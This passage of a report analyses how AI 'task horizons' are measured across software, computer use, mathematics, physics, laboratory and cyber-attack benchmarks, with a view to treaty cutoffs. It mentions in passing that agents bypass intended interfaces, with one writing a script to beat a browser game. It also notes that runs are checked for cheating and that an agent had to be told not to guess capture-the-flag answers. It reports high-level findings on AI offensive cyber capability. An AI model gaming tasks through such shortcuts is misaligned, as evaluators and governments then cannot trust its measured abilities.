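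A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on TH1.1, had already calculated that rate and put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computation. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.) The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

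Forecasters have found it hard to keep up with the growth in task horizons. In January 2026 Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March Cotra's guess was over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week falls between the two forecasts, made seven weeks apart. States that signed an agreement in January to halt at a 40-hour horizon would have had little idea whether the halt was months or years away.

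#### Whether longer tasks are really harder

Horizons well beyond a week may be hard to define as well as expensive to measure. Cotra points out that several people can hardly share a one-hour job such as finding out why a test fails, because each step depends on the one before. But a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, and often benefits from writing down how they fit together. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others.

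Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller pieces would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A very high cutoff in a treaty might add little safety margin. If going from 80-hour to 800-hour tasks requires mostly better organisation and little new ability, a model could pass through that range very quickly.

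### Other software, other hours

Even within software, an AI's measured time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Cotra estimates that such projects would take a person weeks or months, and that agents already seemed to have horizons above 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite was then about 12 hours. If an agreement had set its limit at 40 hours and measured it on unusually well-specified tasks, it might have halted development before METR's suite showed any model near the limit.

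Kwa and colleagues more carefully compared METR's tasks with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from open-source software projects. Among models released in 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks. But o1 had a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes compared with 39 on METR's tasks.

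The likely cause is that SWE-bench Verified underestimates how long its easy problems take people. Its times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. When METR had its own testers try four problems rated at under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating these times makes weak models look weaker than they are, so progress looks too fast.

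Measuring a task horizon may not work at all on some software tasks. SWE-Lancer is a collection of about 1,400 real, paid freelance programming jobs. METR reports OpenAI's finding that a job's price, which should be a fair guide to the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model succeeded. METR has no explanation for this. A cutoff in hours would mean very little on such a suite unless measured hours predicted success where price did not.

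### Why METR's tasks became the standard

METR's series nonetheless has no close rival in public debate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes how people use the results, reports that the AI Futures Project called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The research group Epoch AI republishes the series, but its *METR Time Horizons* page at one point wrongly describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. The page's own account of the method contradicts that description, but a treaty's drafters could easily copy the mistake.

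One attraction of these tasks is that a program marks all of them. A full evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, mostly because of technical problems and the need to check for cheating. Human marking is slower and can be inconsistent. When Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to grade fixes to METR's own code, the correlation between contractors' scores was only 50–60%. The code's maintainers agreed much better, at 88–91%, but the parties to a treaty could not rely on finding such people for every task. Rival governments would also have reason to prefer a marking program that both could inspect.

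Running the tests is also cheap compared with paying people to do the work. In the first study, more than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of an expert's pay for the same task. Making the tasks is the expensive part. Timing three people on each of 20 forty-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, not counting failed attempts, which is almost as long as all the human attempts behind METR's first suite. Extending the suite to cover a 40-hour cutoff properly would therefore cost far more than anything METR did in 2025, though very little for a government.

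Another reason to use these tasks is their relevance to AI research. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes them as indicative of work that could help AI agents assist in that research. Anyone who fears that AI will rapidly improve itself would want to measure that kind of work first. Kwa and colleagues consider substantial automation of AI research likely once the best models' horizon reaches tens of hours, which is the best argument in METR's own work for a cutoff near 40 hours. They focused on a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, partly because new employees often start to produce economic value after about that time. They could not rule out that AI with a one-month horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm.

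The features that make the tasks easy to use also limit what they cover. A program can mark only work whose success can be defined in advance, and AI companies can train models on such work more easily than on anything else. METR also tends to build tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, so the selection may not be neutral even within software. The original tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other people or AI agents. Their environments rarely change unless the agent changes them, and few penalize a single mistake. An agent that breaks something can usually try again, whereas the same mistake at a real company might lose customers' data.

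The original tasks don't require a mouse either. An agent can complete every HCAST task by typing commands and editing text, and most involve no images. Kwa and colleagues explain that AI systems were relatively better at text, so METR's main series began with the kind of computer work that suited them best.

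## Computer use, driving and video tasks

METR's main series leaves out tasks that need a mouse. This made it easier to build, but much office work consists of clicking through windows, menus and forms. METR's July 2025 study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, was the first broad comparison of horizons on different kinds of work. METR ran almost no new tests. It chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find published scores for many leading AI systems. It then converted the scores into horizons. The model data end in early 2025, so the systems the study covers are now well over a year old.

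The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on programming, maths contests and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's own software tasks fell in the middle of this group. Horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. METR found no field in which growth was slower than exponential.

METR warns that results from any single benchmark are noisy and that the selection of benchmarks favours work AI is good at. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks barely test.

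### Two-minute jobs on a desktop

OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, gives an agent a short instruction and a working desktop with ordinary programs such as LibreOffice and Chrome. The task might be to resize an image or reformat a document. The agent receives a screenshot, clicks or types, receives a new screenshot, and continues until it considers the task done. A program then checks the result. WebArena sets tasks on working copies of everyday websites, and the agents in METR's comparison read the code behind each page instead of a screenshot.

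METR took human times for OSWorld from the lengths of demonstrations that the benchmark's makers had published, and for WebArena from public recordings of people doing the tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) gives OSWorld's median human time as about 112 seconds. The best AI system at the time completed 42.5% of the tasks.

An agent that completes 42.5% of these tasks has a horizon of roughly 1.8 minutes, about a sixtieth of the 110 minutes that o3 reached on METR's software tasks. This estimate assumes METR's usual slope of 0.6 and a typical task length of about 2.6 minutes, found by dividing 112 seconds by people's 72% success rate, as METR does.

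METR describes computer use as about two years behind the other fields. A 50-fold gap in task horizon is between five and six doublings, which would take nearly two years at four months each. But METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume the slope, so it considers this result especially uncertain. It also had too few examples of fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up.

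### Hours at the wheel

METR used a different method for driving, based on data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. It counted an hour's drive as success on a one-hour task if the system never disengaged, meaning the human driver never had to take over. METR took the distances between disengagements from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. It converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

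If disengagements happen at a constant rate, a car has a 50% chance of completing a drive that lasts ln(2), or about 0.69, times the average time between them. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes. METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while the horizon on a maths contest in the same study doubled about every three months.

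The slow growth may reflect Tesla more than self-driving in general. METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data. Tesla owners may also turn the system on only where they expect it to work, which would make its measured horizon too long.

An hour of driving also differs from an hour of work on a software project, because a 40-hour drive is a series of similar short stretches. It resembles the thousand separate maths problems that METR does not count as one long task. To reach a 40-hour horizon, a car would need to average about 58 hours between disengagements. Such a car would be impressively reliable, but a government would learn little from it about whether AI could carry out a week-long plan.

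### Long videos, short questions

Video tasks can be measured in hours by the length of the video. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos of up to an hour, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from these scores that the model would drop below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That is a horizon of nearly 17 hours for a model from 2024, when the best models had software horizons of well under an hour.

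This is probably because a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps. The questions are about equally long whatever the length of the video, and a person with a video player can skip to the relevant part. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that contain the answer. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so there may be no effect.

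Other video benchmarks gave similar results. On LongVideoBench, whose videos last from eight seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's score dropped by only 10% between the shortest group of videos and the longest. METR therefore left video out of its main analysis. It could not find measurements of how long people take to answer such questions, and answer time might predict difficulty better than video length.

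Chess is an even more extreme example of a task horizon that doesn't carry over to other work. Ho cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's argument that a similar analysis of chess would have given AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. A treaty cutoff based on chess would have taken effect before any AI development needed to be halted.

### Clicks, tools and the length of the tasks

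METR suggested poor tools as one reason for the short computer-use horizons. The OSWorld paper had reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it examined. The agents often planned the right steps and then clicked in the wrong place. But agents on WebArena could read the page's code, and their horizons were also about 50 times shorter than those in other fields, so poor aim is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

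Later models support this conclusion. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find the right place to click on a screenshot. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means about two-thirds fewer errors. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark of much longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra's partial score was 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which closed only a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

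*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced this benchmark, reaches a similar conclusion from recordings of failed attempts. Agents usually handled individual programs well, but they failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it.

Better tools help somewhat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks when it could send several actions at once and 18.5% when it had to send them one by one. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 18.2% and 13.9%. Working from still screenshots can also cause problems. In one task, a pop-up moved across a travel website while the agent was deciding what to do, so the agent clicked where the close button had been. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that agents spent 75% to 94% of their total time on the original OSWorld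 tasks planning and reflecting, during which the screen can change.

The same AI can also have different horizons on different suites partly because of how quickly people do the tasks. A person closes a moving pop-up almost without thinking, so it adds only a second or two to the human time, but it may defeat an agent. In OSWorld 2.0, only 11.1% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. On METR's software tasks, people spend time refreshing their memory, which models don't need to do. This adds to the human time, so the same AI can have a longer horizon on those tasks.

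An agent that fails most two-minute tasks has a horizon below two minutes, even if longer tasks are added to the benchmark. The low horizons on OSWorld in early 2025 therefore can't be explained by its tasks being short. Short tasks became a problem only when agents started passing nearly all of them.

### After OSWorld filled up

When OSWorld appeared, the best agent completed 12.24% of its tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru. In July 2025 its developer, XLANG Lab, released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions and tasks that website changes had broken.

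By June 2026, the leading models' scores were close together. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7%, Opus 4.8 at 83.4%, Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the top agent, from the company Intelligence-Indeed, at 90.2%. These agents score higher than the people in the original study, who completed 72% of the uncorrected tasks.

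OSWorld is now close to saturation, so its scores no longer measure how far computer use lags behind software tasks. A horizon calculated from such high scores depends mostly on the assumed slope, and OSWorld has only two-minute tasks for checking that slope.

Developers have responded with longer tests. *OS-Marathon* (2026) uses long, repetitive workflows, which test whether an agent can keep going. But if the repetitions are independent, they don't make a long task in METR's sense. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are designed not to rely on repetition. Their steps depend on one another, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

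In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must claim expenses for a conference trip. It reads the reimbursement rules, finds receipts among emails, checks them against bank charges and looks up an employee number in an old report. A new email can arrive during the task and change what the claim should contain. One recorded attempt took 493 steps.

XLANG Lab scores each task on an average of about 27 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint an agent meets, while strict completion requires all of them. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best results, with a partial score of 54.8% and strict completion of 20.6%. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of tasks expected to take a human under 45 minutes, 16.7% of those expected to take between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of those expected to take more than 163 minutes.

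Scores rose quickly over the summer. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a partial score of 77.9% in September, and the AI company Vellum reports strict completion of 41.7% for the same model. OpenAI points out that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its own tests of Fable 5.1, so those changes may explain part of the improvement.

METR's method for overall scores can turn these results into rough horizons. The estimates below treat every task as having its suite's median length, with the correction for human failures on the older suite only:

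| System and date | Suite | Tasks completed | Horizon at slope 0.6 | Horizon at slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system, May 2025 | OSWorld | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% | 21 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Intelligence-Indeed's agent, August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 90.2% | 34 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
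| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 41.7% | 65 minutes | 44 minutes |

The assumed slope makes the least difference when the score is near 50%, so the last row gives the best current estimate, about an hour. GPT-6 Astra, also from September, can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 to 55 times longer, close to the gap that METR found in 2025. AI has improved enormously at both computer use and software tasks since then, and the gap has probably not closed.

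This comparison could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The human times in OSWorld 2.0 are coarse, since annotators chose ranges such as "2–5 hours". The result also depends heavily on the pass mark. If Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9% counted as its success rate, its horizon would be almost seven hours and the gap only about sixfold. That would be too generous, since an expense claim with the wrong account code is not finished, but it is harsh to fail hours of work completely over one wrong detail out of 27.

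Some of the failures may also come from flaws in the test rather than in the agents. Reviewers found signs of a possible mismatch between the task and its environment or scoring program in about 40% of the attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In one case, Opus 4.7 noticed that a visa applicant's financial certificate showed too little money, asked the user for a corrected one and submitted the application, but lost marks because of a fault in the scoring program.

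It is also unclear how much of the score measures computer use. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks across all their attempts. In a browser game, GPT-5.5 reached the target score with a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. A government worried about what AI can accomplish might count the script as a success, but one that chose computer use to test skills other than programming would have to forbid such scripts.

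*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that horizon trends from software carry over only partly to computer use. Tasks that take humans longer also took agents more steps, but human time was a weaker predictor of whether agents succeeded. The September scores may already be out of date, because OpenAI has since released a model with better computer use (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Even OSWorld 2.0 has no task with an expected time above six hours, so testing computer use against a 40-hour cutoff would require a suite of much longer tasks.

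## Mathematics and science tasks

Mathematics and physics could provide a treaty with tasks of almost any length, from one-minute exercises to conjectures that have been unsolved for a century. But nobody has timed the long tasks, and the best models now rarely fail at the short ones. In early 2025 they still failed at many short tasks, and in METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, models had about the same horizons on science questions and contest mathematics as on software. These horizons were 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months.

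### Exam questions with guessed times

METR had very little data on how long people take to answer these questions. For MATH, which consists of contest problems in five levels of difficulty, METR's Thomas Kwa built a simple app and tried 28 problems without a calculator, getting 24 right. Those attempts are the entire human baseline. For LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test, the times are about 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on Kwa's preparation for job interviews. GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, does have time estimates from two experts per question.

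The AIME, an American contest for strong school students, has 15 questions and lasts three hours. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or roughly 24 minutes compared with 5. It then divided each question's time by the chance that a contestant who usually gets about ten questions right would solve it. That chance falls from 98% for the first question to 10% for the last, so the last question counts as a task of about four hours, which is longer than the whole exam.

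This adjustment widens the range of task lengths from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold. A horizon on the AIME therefore depends more on how rarely people solve a question than on how long they spend on it. METR acknowledges that all the lengths would be shorter if it based them on the contest's top scorers.

LiveCodeBench has a similar problem. Models succeed much less often on its hard problems than on its easy ones. If success fell with task length at the same rate as on METR's own suite, a drop that steep would mean the hard problems take people about 40 times as long as the easy ones. Kwa estimates that they take five times as long. METR thinks a 40-fold difference is unlikely and suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways that have little to do with length.

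On GPQA Diamond, the link between human time and model success weakened as models improved. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored poorly, did noticeably worse on questions that experts expected to take longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored well, did almost as well on those as on the short ones. METR left out a few models whose slopes fell below its minimum of 0.25.

METR suggests errors in the answer key as one possible cause but did not test this. If a tenth of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would lose a tenth of the marks on short and long questions alike, so its results would show no relationship with how long the questions take humans.

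### Errors in the answer key

Such errors are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six of them. On the three that use published exercises and exam questions, they examined 152 apparent mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong official answers or bad marking. One marking program gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same number.

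The corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, from the published 32.3% to 87.5%. Assuming METR's usual slope and tasks of equal length, that increase would make a model's horizon about 22 times longer, moving it from under two hours to 40 hours without any change in the model's ability.

The corrected score probably overstates the difference a little, because it covers 54 problems and the published one covers 70. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems before Ansari and colleagues changed any questions, so most of the gap comes from marking. On four of the other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions the model had failed on every attempt. Removing the flawed ones tends to raise the model's score, while flawed questions that it happened to get right stay in the test.

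A treaty would need an agreed way to correct its answer key, because a government could try to delay a halt by disputing the marking of a few dozen problems.

### A day's calculation for under three dollars

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations collected from physicists, each with an answer that an agent could neither look up nor guess. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and an expert in a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

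If every problem takes a person eight hours, a score of 49 out of 50 corresponds to a horizon of about 720 hours at METR's usual slope, or more than four months of full-time work. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, which corresponds to about 130 hours, or about three weeks. That difference comes from three problems, and Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once. Nobody timed people on the full set, and if a typical problem takes two hours instead of eight, Opus 5.5 would be below a 40-hour cutoff.

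It is also unclear whose time should count. In one problem, the agent has to redo a published black-hole calculation in four dimensions of spacetime instead of five. One of the original paper's authors did this in about a day, starting from the earlier work. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people able to do it would have needed several days, mainly to reconstruct the old calculation. Two weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

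These problems may take people a long time partly for reasons that don't make them harder for AI. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 46 problems without web search, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. A person would have to find those papers and work through them, which adds hours to the human time. Looking up forgotten commands similarly adds to the human time on METR's software tasks.

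#### The same problems with and without tools

Access to tools can also change the result. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 43 theoretical physics problems, both without tools and with information retrieval and symbolic algebra software. DeepSeek v4 Pro completed 56% of the problems without tools and 77% with them, while Qwen3.7-Max went from 19% to 40%. By METR's formula, either improvement would roughly triple the horizon. With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only two more problems, and GLM-5.2 completed one fewer.

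Tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67 but left conceptual errors about the same. The two tests also differed in how much the models could interact and compute, so tools may not explain the whole improvement. A treaty would still have to specify these conditions, because a government could otherwise lower a model's measured horizon by testing it without tools.

Chandra and colleagues marked only the final numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues also marked the reasoning. On a separate set of 63 problems, models had to derive results that physicists had published. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right but completed only 68% of the problems. Most of its errors were missing or unsupported steps, such as stating a result without deriving it. Scoring by parts instead of whole problems would make the model's horizon about four times longer.

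### Problems that nobody had solved

AI has also solved problems that people could not. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

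Claude should not be given a horizon of 167 years for this proof, because mathematicians did not work on the problem continuously and later attempts could use published partial results. Claude also did not work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A horizon describes what an agent can do by itself, so a joint proof is neither a pass nor a fail.

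Even a fully autonomous proof would have no human baseline if it solved a problem that every human has failed to solve. Neither of METR's two ways of handling failed human attempts works in that case. Ignoring the failures leaves no times, and dividing by the success rate means dividing by zero. At most, researchers could establish a minimum time, and only if the people who failed had recorded their hours.

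#### Asking mathematicians to guess

The mathematicians who proposed the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems estimated how long the person best able to solve each one would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their estimates ranged from one to four weeks for the easiest problems to three to ten years for the hardest. The easiest would be ideal for testing a 40-hour cutoff if the estimates were reliable, but the mathematicians warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

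AI has since solved one of these problems, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* estimates that an expert would need one to three months to solve it, and that five to ten mathematicians had made a serious attempt. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that Brian and Larson had tried several times themselves. A single success on a list of mostly unsolved problems is little evidence of how often an agent succeeds at problems of that length, so it doesn't show that the AI's horizon is far beyond 40 hours.

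The list would also be a poor suite for reasons unrelated to the guesses. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its checking programs could accept, so even a perfect agent would fail some of them. The list also includes only problems whose answers a program can check, which usually means constructing a specific mathematical object or an algorithm, and AI may be unusually good at such problems.

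The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that human solving time is not a good way to think about difficulty. The best students have about an hour and a half for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a professional mathematician would often take longer.

#### A fixed list of open problems

Announcements of new proofs rarely include how many problems the AI failed to solve. To get a success rate, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) used 68 conjectures from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help, within $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

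With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One dated from 1931. The model solved another, about colouring infinite networks, in all six attempts, and at least one of its arguments was elementary. That conjecture had probably been difficult because nobody had thought of the right idea, and someone who did might have needed only days to solve it. Experts can judge this better once they have studied an AI's proof, as they have done for a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But their judgement would still not measure how long people would have taken to find the proof.

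The effect of having no human times becomes clear if GPT-6 Astra's results are put into METR's formula. The task lengths for the Erdős problems below are pure assumptions, with a working year counted as 2,000 hours:

| Test and score | Assumed human time per problem | Horizon at slope 0.6 | Horizon at slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval, 49 of 50 | 8 hours | 720 hours | 64,000 hours |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2 of 68 | 1 working year | 35 hours | 37 minutes |
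| FrontierMath Erdős, 2 of 68 | 10 working years | 350 hours | 6 hours |

A halt set at a 40-hour task horizon would already have begun if the horizon were based on the physics calculations. For the Erdős problems, that depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The Erdős scores may also be too low, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the argument in Lean.

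Problems that someone has solved but not published would be a better source of long mathematical tasks. First Proof, a project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, uses such problems from mathematicians' own research. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. If the contributors recorded their working hours, the problems could have a real human baseline, although it would come from people who chose the problems and already knew the area. Marking would also require many experts, as the organisers needed thirty referees for 39 submitted proofs.

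### From solving a problem to running a research programme

An agent that can do a day's calculation in an hour may still be unable to choose which calculations are worth doing. Chandra and colleagues describe theoretical physics as a sequence in which people construct a theory, ask useful questions about it and then turn those questions into calculations. Their test covers only the end of that sequence, because they deliberately collected what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case.

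Chandra and colleagues have also found agents poor at changing direction. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting, but the agents they have worked with rarely do this well. When asked to suggest new problems, those agents concentrated on details that physicists would find dull. Chandra and colleagues present these as personal impressions that they cannot quantify, and other physicists may have had better experiences.

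Adamczewski and Bloom make the same distinction in mathematics, where Litt has written that finding the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it. Whoever chooses a test problem has already found the statement to prove, so a suite of calculations and proofs could show a horizon of months for an agent that could not run a month-long research project. The opposite error is also possible. AI that supplied thousands of difficult proofs to human researchers could speed up science enormously without ever choosing a question, and a government might want to act before AI could choose questions too.

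### Laboratory work

Horizons are even harder to measure for laboratory experiments. The closest thing to physical work in METR's 2025 study, apart from driving, was RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR took the human time for 18 tasks from the length of the benchmark's demonstrations. It had no results for individual tasks, so it could not check whether longer ones were harder. Moving simulated objects also leaves out most of what a biologist or chemist does.

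Much laboratory time is also spent waiting. If a scientist spends 20 minutes preparing a cell culture and leaves it to grow for two days, the task takes either 20 minutes or 48 hours, depending on whether waiting counts. If it counts, even a simple experiment like this one exceeds a 40-hour cutoff. If it doesn't, an agent gets no credit for planning around the delay, which can be a large part of running experiments well.

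A language model also needs a robot or a human assistant to carry out its instructions, so the test partly measures how well the robot or assistant performs. METR can reset a software task and run it again, but every attempt at an experiment uses up materials and equipment time. An experiment can also fail because of a contaminated sample, even if the agent made no mistake. Giving 228 laboratory tasks six attempts each, as METR does with its software tasks, would require 1,368 experiments for every model.

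Written tests avoid these problems by leaving out the laboratory. METR has suggested adding ProtocolQA, a set of questions about biological laboratory procedures, to its comparison. Good answers would not show that a model could guide someone through the procedure. Luca Righetti recommends a controlled trial with non-experts, which would test that directly. The trial would measure how much a model changes how often or how quickly people succeed. A government could use that result to set a limit but could not convert it into a 40-hour horizon.

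## Cyber-attack tasks

Testing an agent on cyber attacks avoids many of the problems of testing it on laboratory experiments. A tester can let the agent attack a simulated computer, check automatically whether the attack worked, and restore the computer for another attempt. METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but METR combines their results with those from other software tasks into a single number.

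It makes sense to measure cyber-attack tasks separately because an AI that can break into well-protected networks by itself is directly dangerous, whereas a long horizon on ordinary programming is worrying mainly for what it suggests about other abilities. In June 2026, the Five Eyes alliance of intelligence agencies warned that the most advanced models could overcome prevailing cybersecurity know-how within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its coming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

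Some evidence also shows what AI adds to an attacker's ability, which is the kind of evidence Righetti recommends. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 to solve difficult hacking puzzles. Both novices and technically skilled people found the harder puzzles very difficult. With newer AI agents, people without cyber expertise can solve all the puzzles.

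### From puzzles to simulated networks

Most cyber suites consist of capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. Each challenge hides a "flag", a unique string of characters that a contestant can reach only by exploiting a weakness in a program or website. A program compares the submitted string with the right one, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. The format still allows some shortcuts, since one competitor had to instruct an AI agent not to guess flags from their likely meaning.

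The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a set of similar self-contained tasks that it calls a narrow suite. The tasks range from non-expert to expert level, and AISI used 70 of them to compare models in July 2026. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving 73% of the expert-level tasks.

A real attack usually takes many such steps, and an early mistake can make the later ones impossible. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and the full attack takes 32 steps. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* puts the time a human would need at about 20 hours.

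### Six minutes or an hour

Two independent studies in 2025 applied METR's method to cyber attacks and found time horizons that differed by about a factor of ten. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) used a public competition with 62 challenges, where nearly 4,000 human teams solved at least one challenge. It found a 50% horizon of about an hour, close to METR's figure for software at the time. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five benchmarks, with tasks lasting from half a second to 25 hours, and found a horizon of six minutes.

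Much of the difference may come from whom they timed. Petrov and Volkov used the median participant's time from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. That presumably includes time spent sleeping or trying other challenges, so it may overstate how long tasks take. For one benchmark, Peters used the fastest team's time, and then based many of the other estimates on those times. Peters agrees that this could largely explain why the cyber horizons are so far below METR's software horizons.

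The AI agents also had different chances to succeed. Peters (2025) gave each model a single attempt and acknowledges this limitation in *Extending cyber task horizons*, while Petrov and Volkov let outside teams compete to get the best results from AI. The best team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent software and solved 20 of the 62 challenges. Petrov and Volkov's own best agent solved five, because about two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines and they had not designed it to do that. If all the challenges were equally long, METR's formula at its usual slope would give the best team's agent a horizon seven times longer than that of Petrov and Volkov's agent.

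Peters estimated a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the two studies equals nearly 17 months of progress.

### Larger studies in 2026

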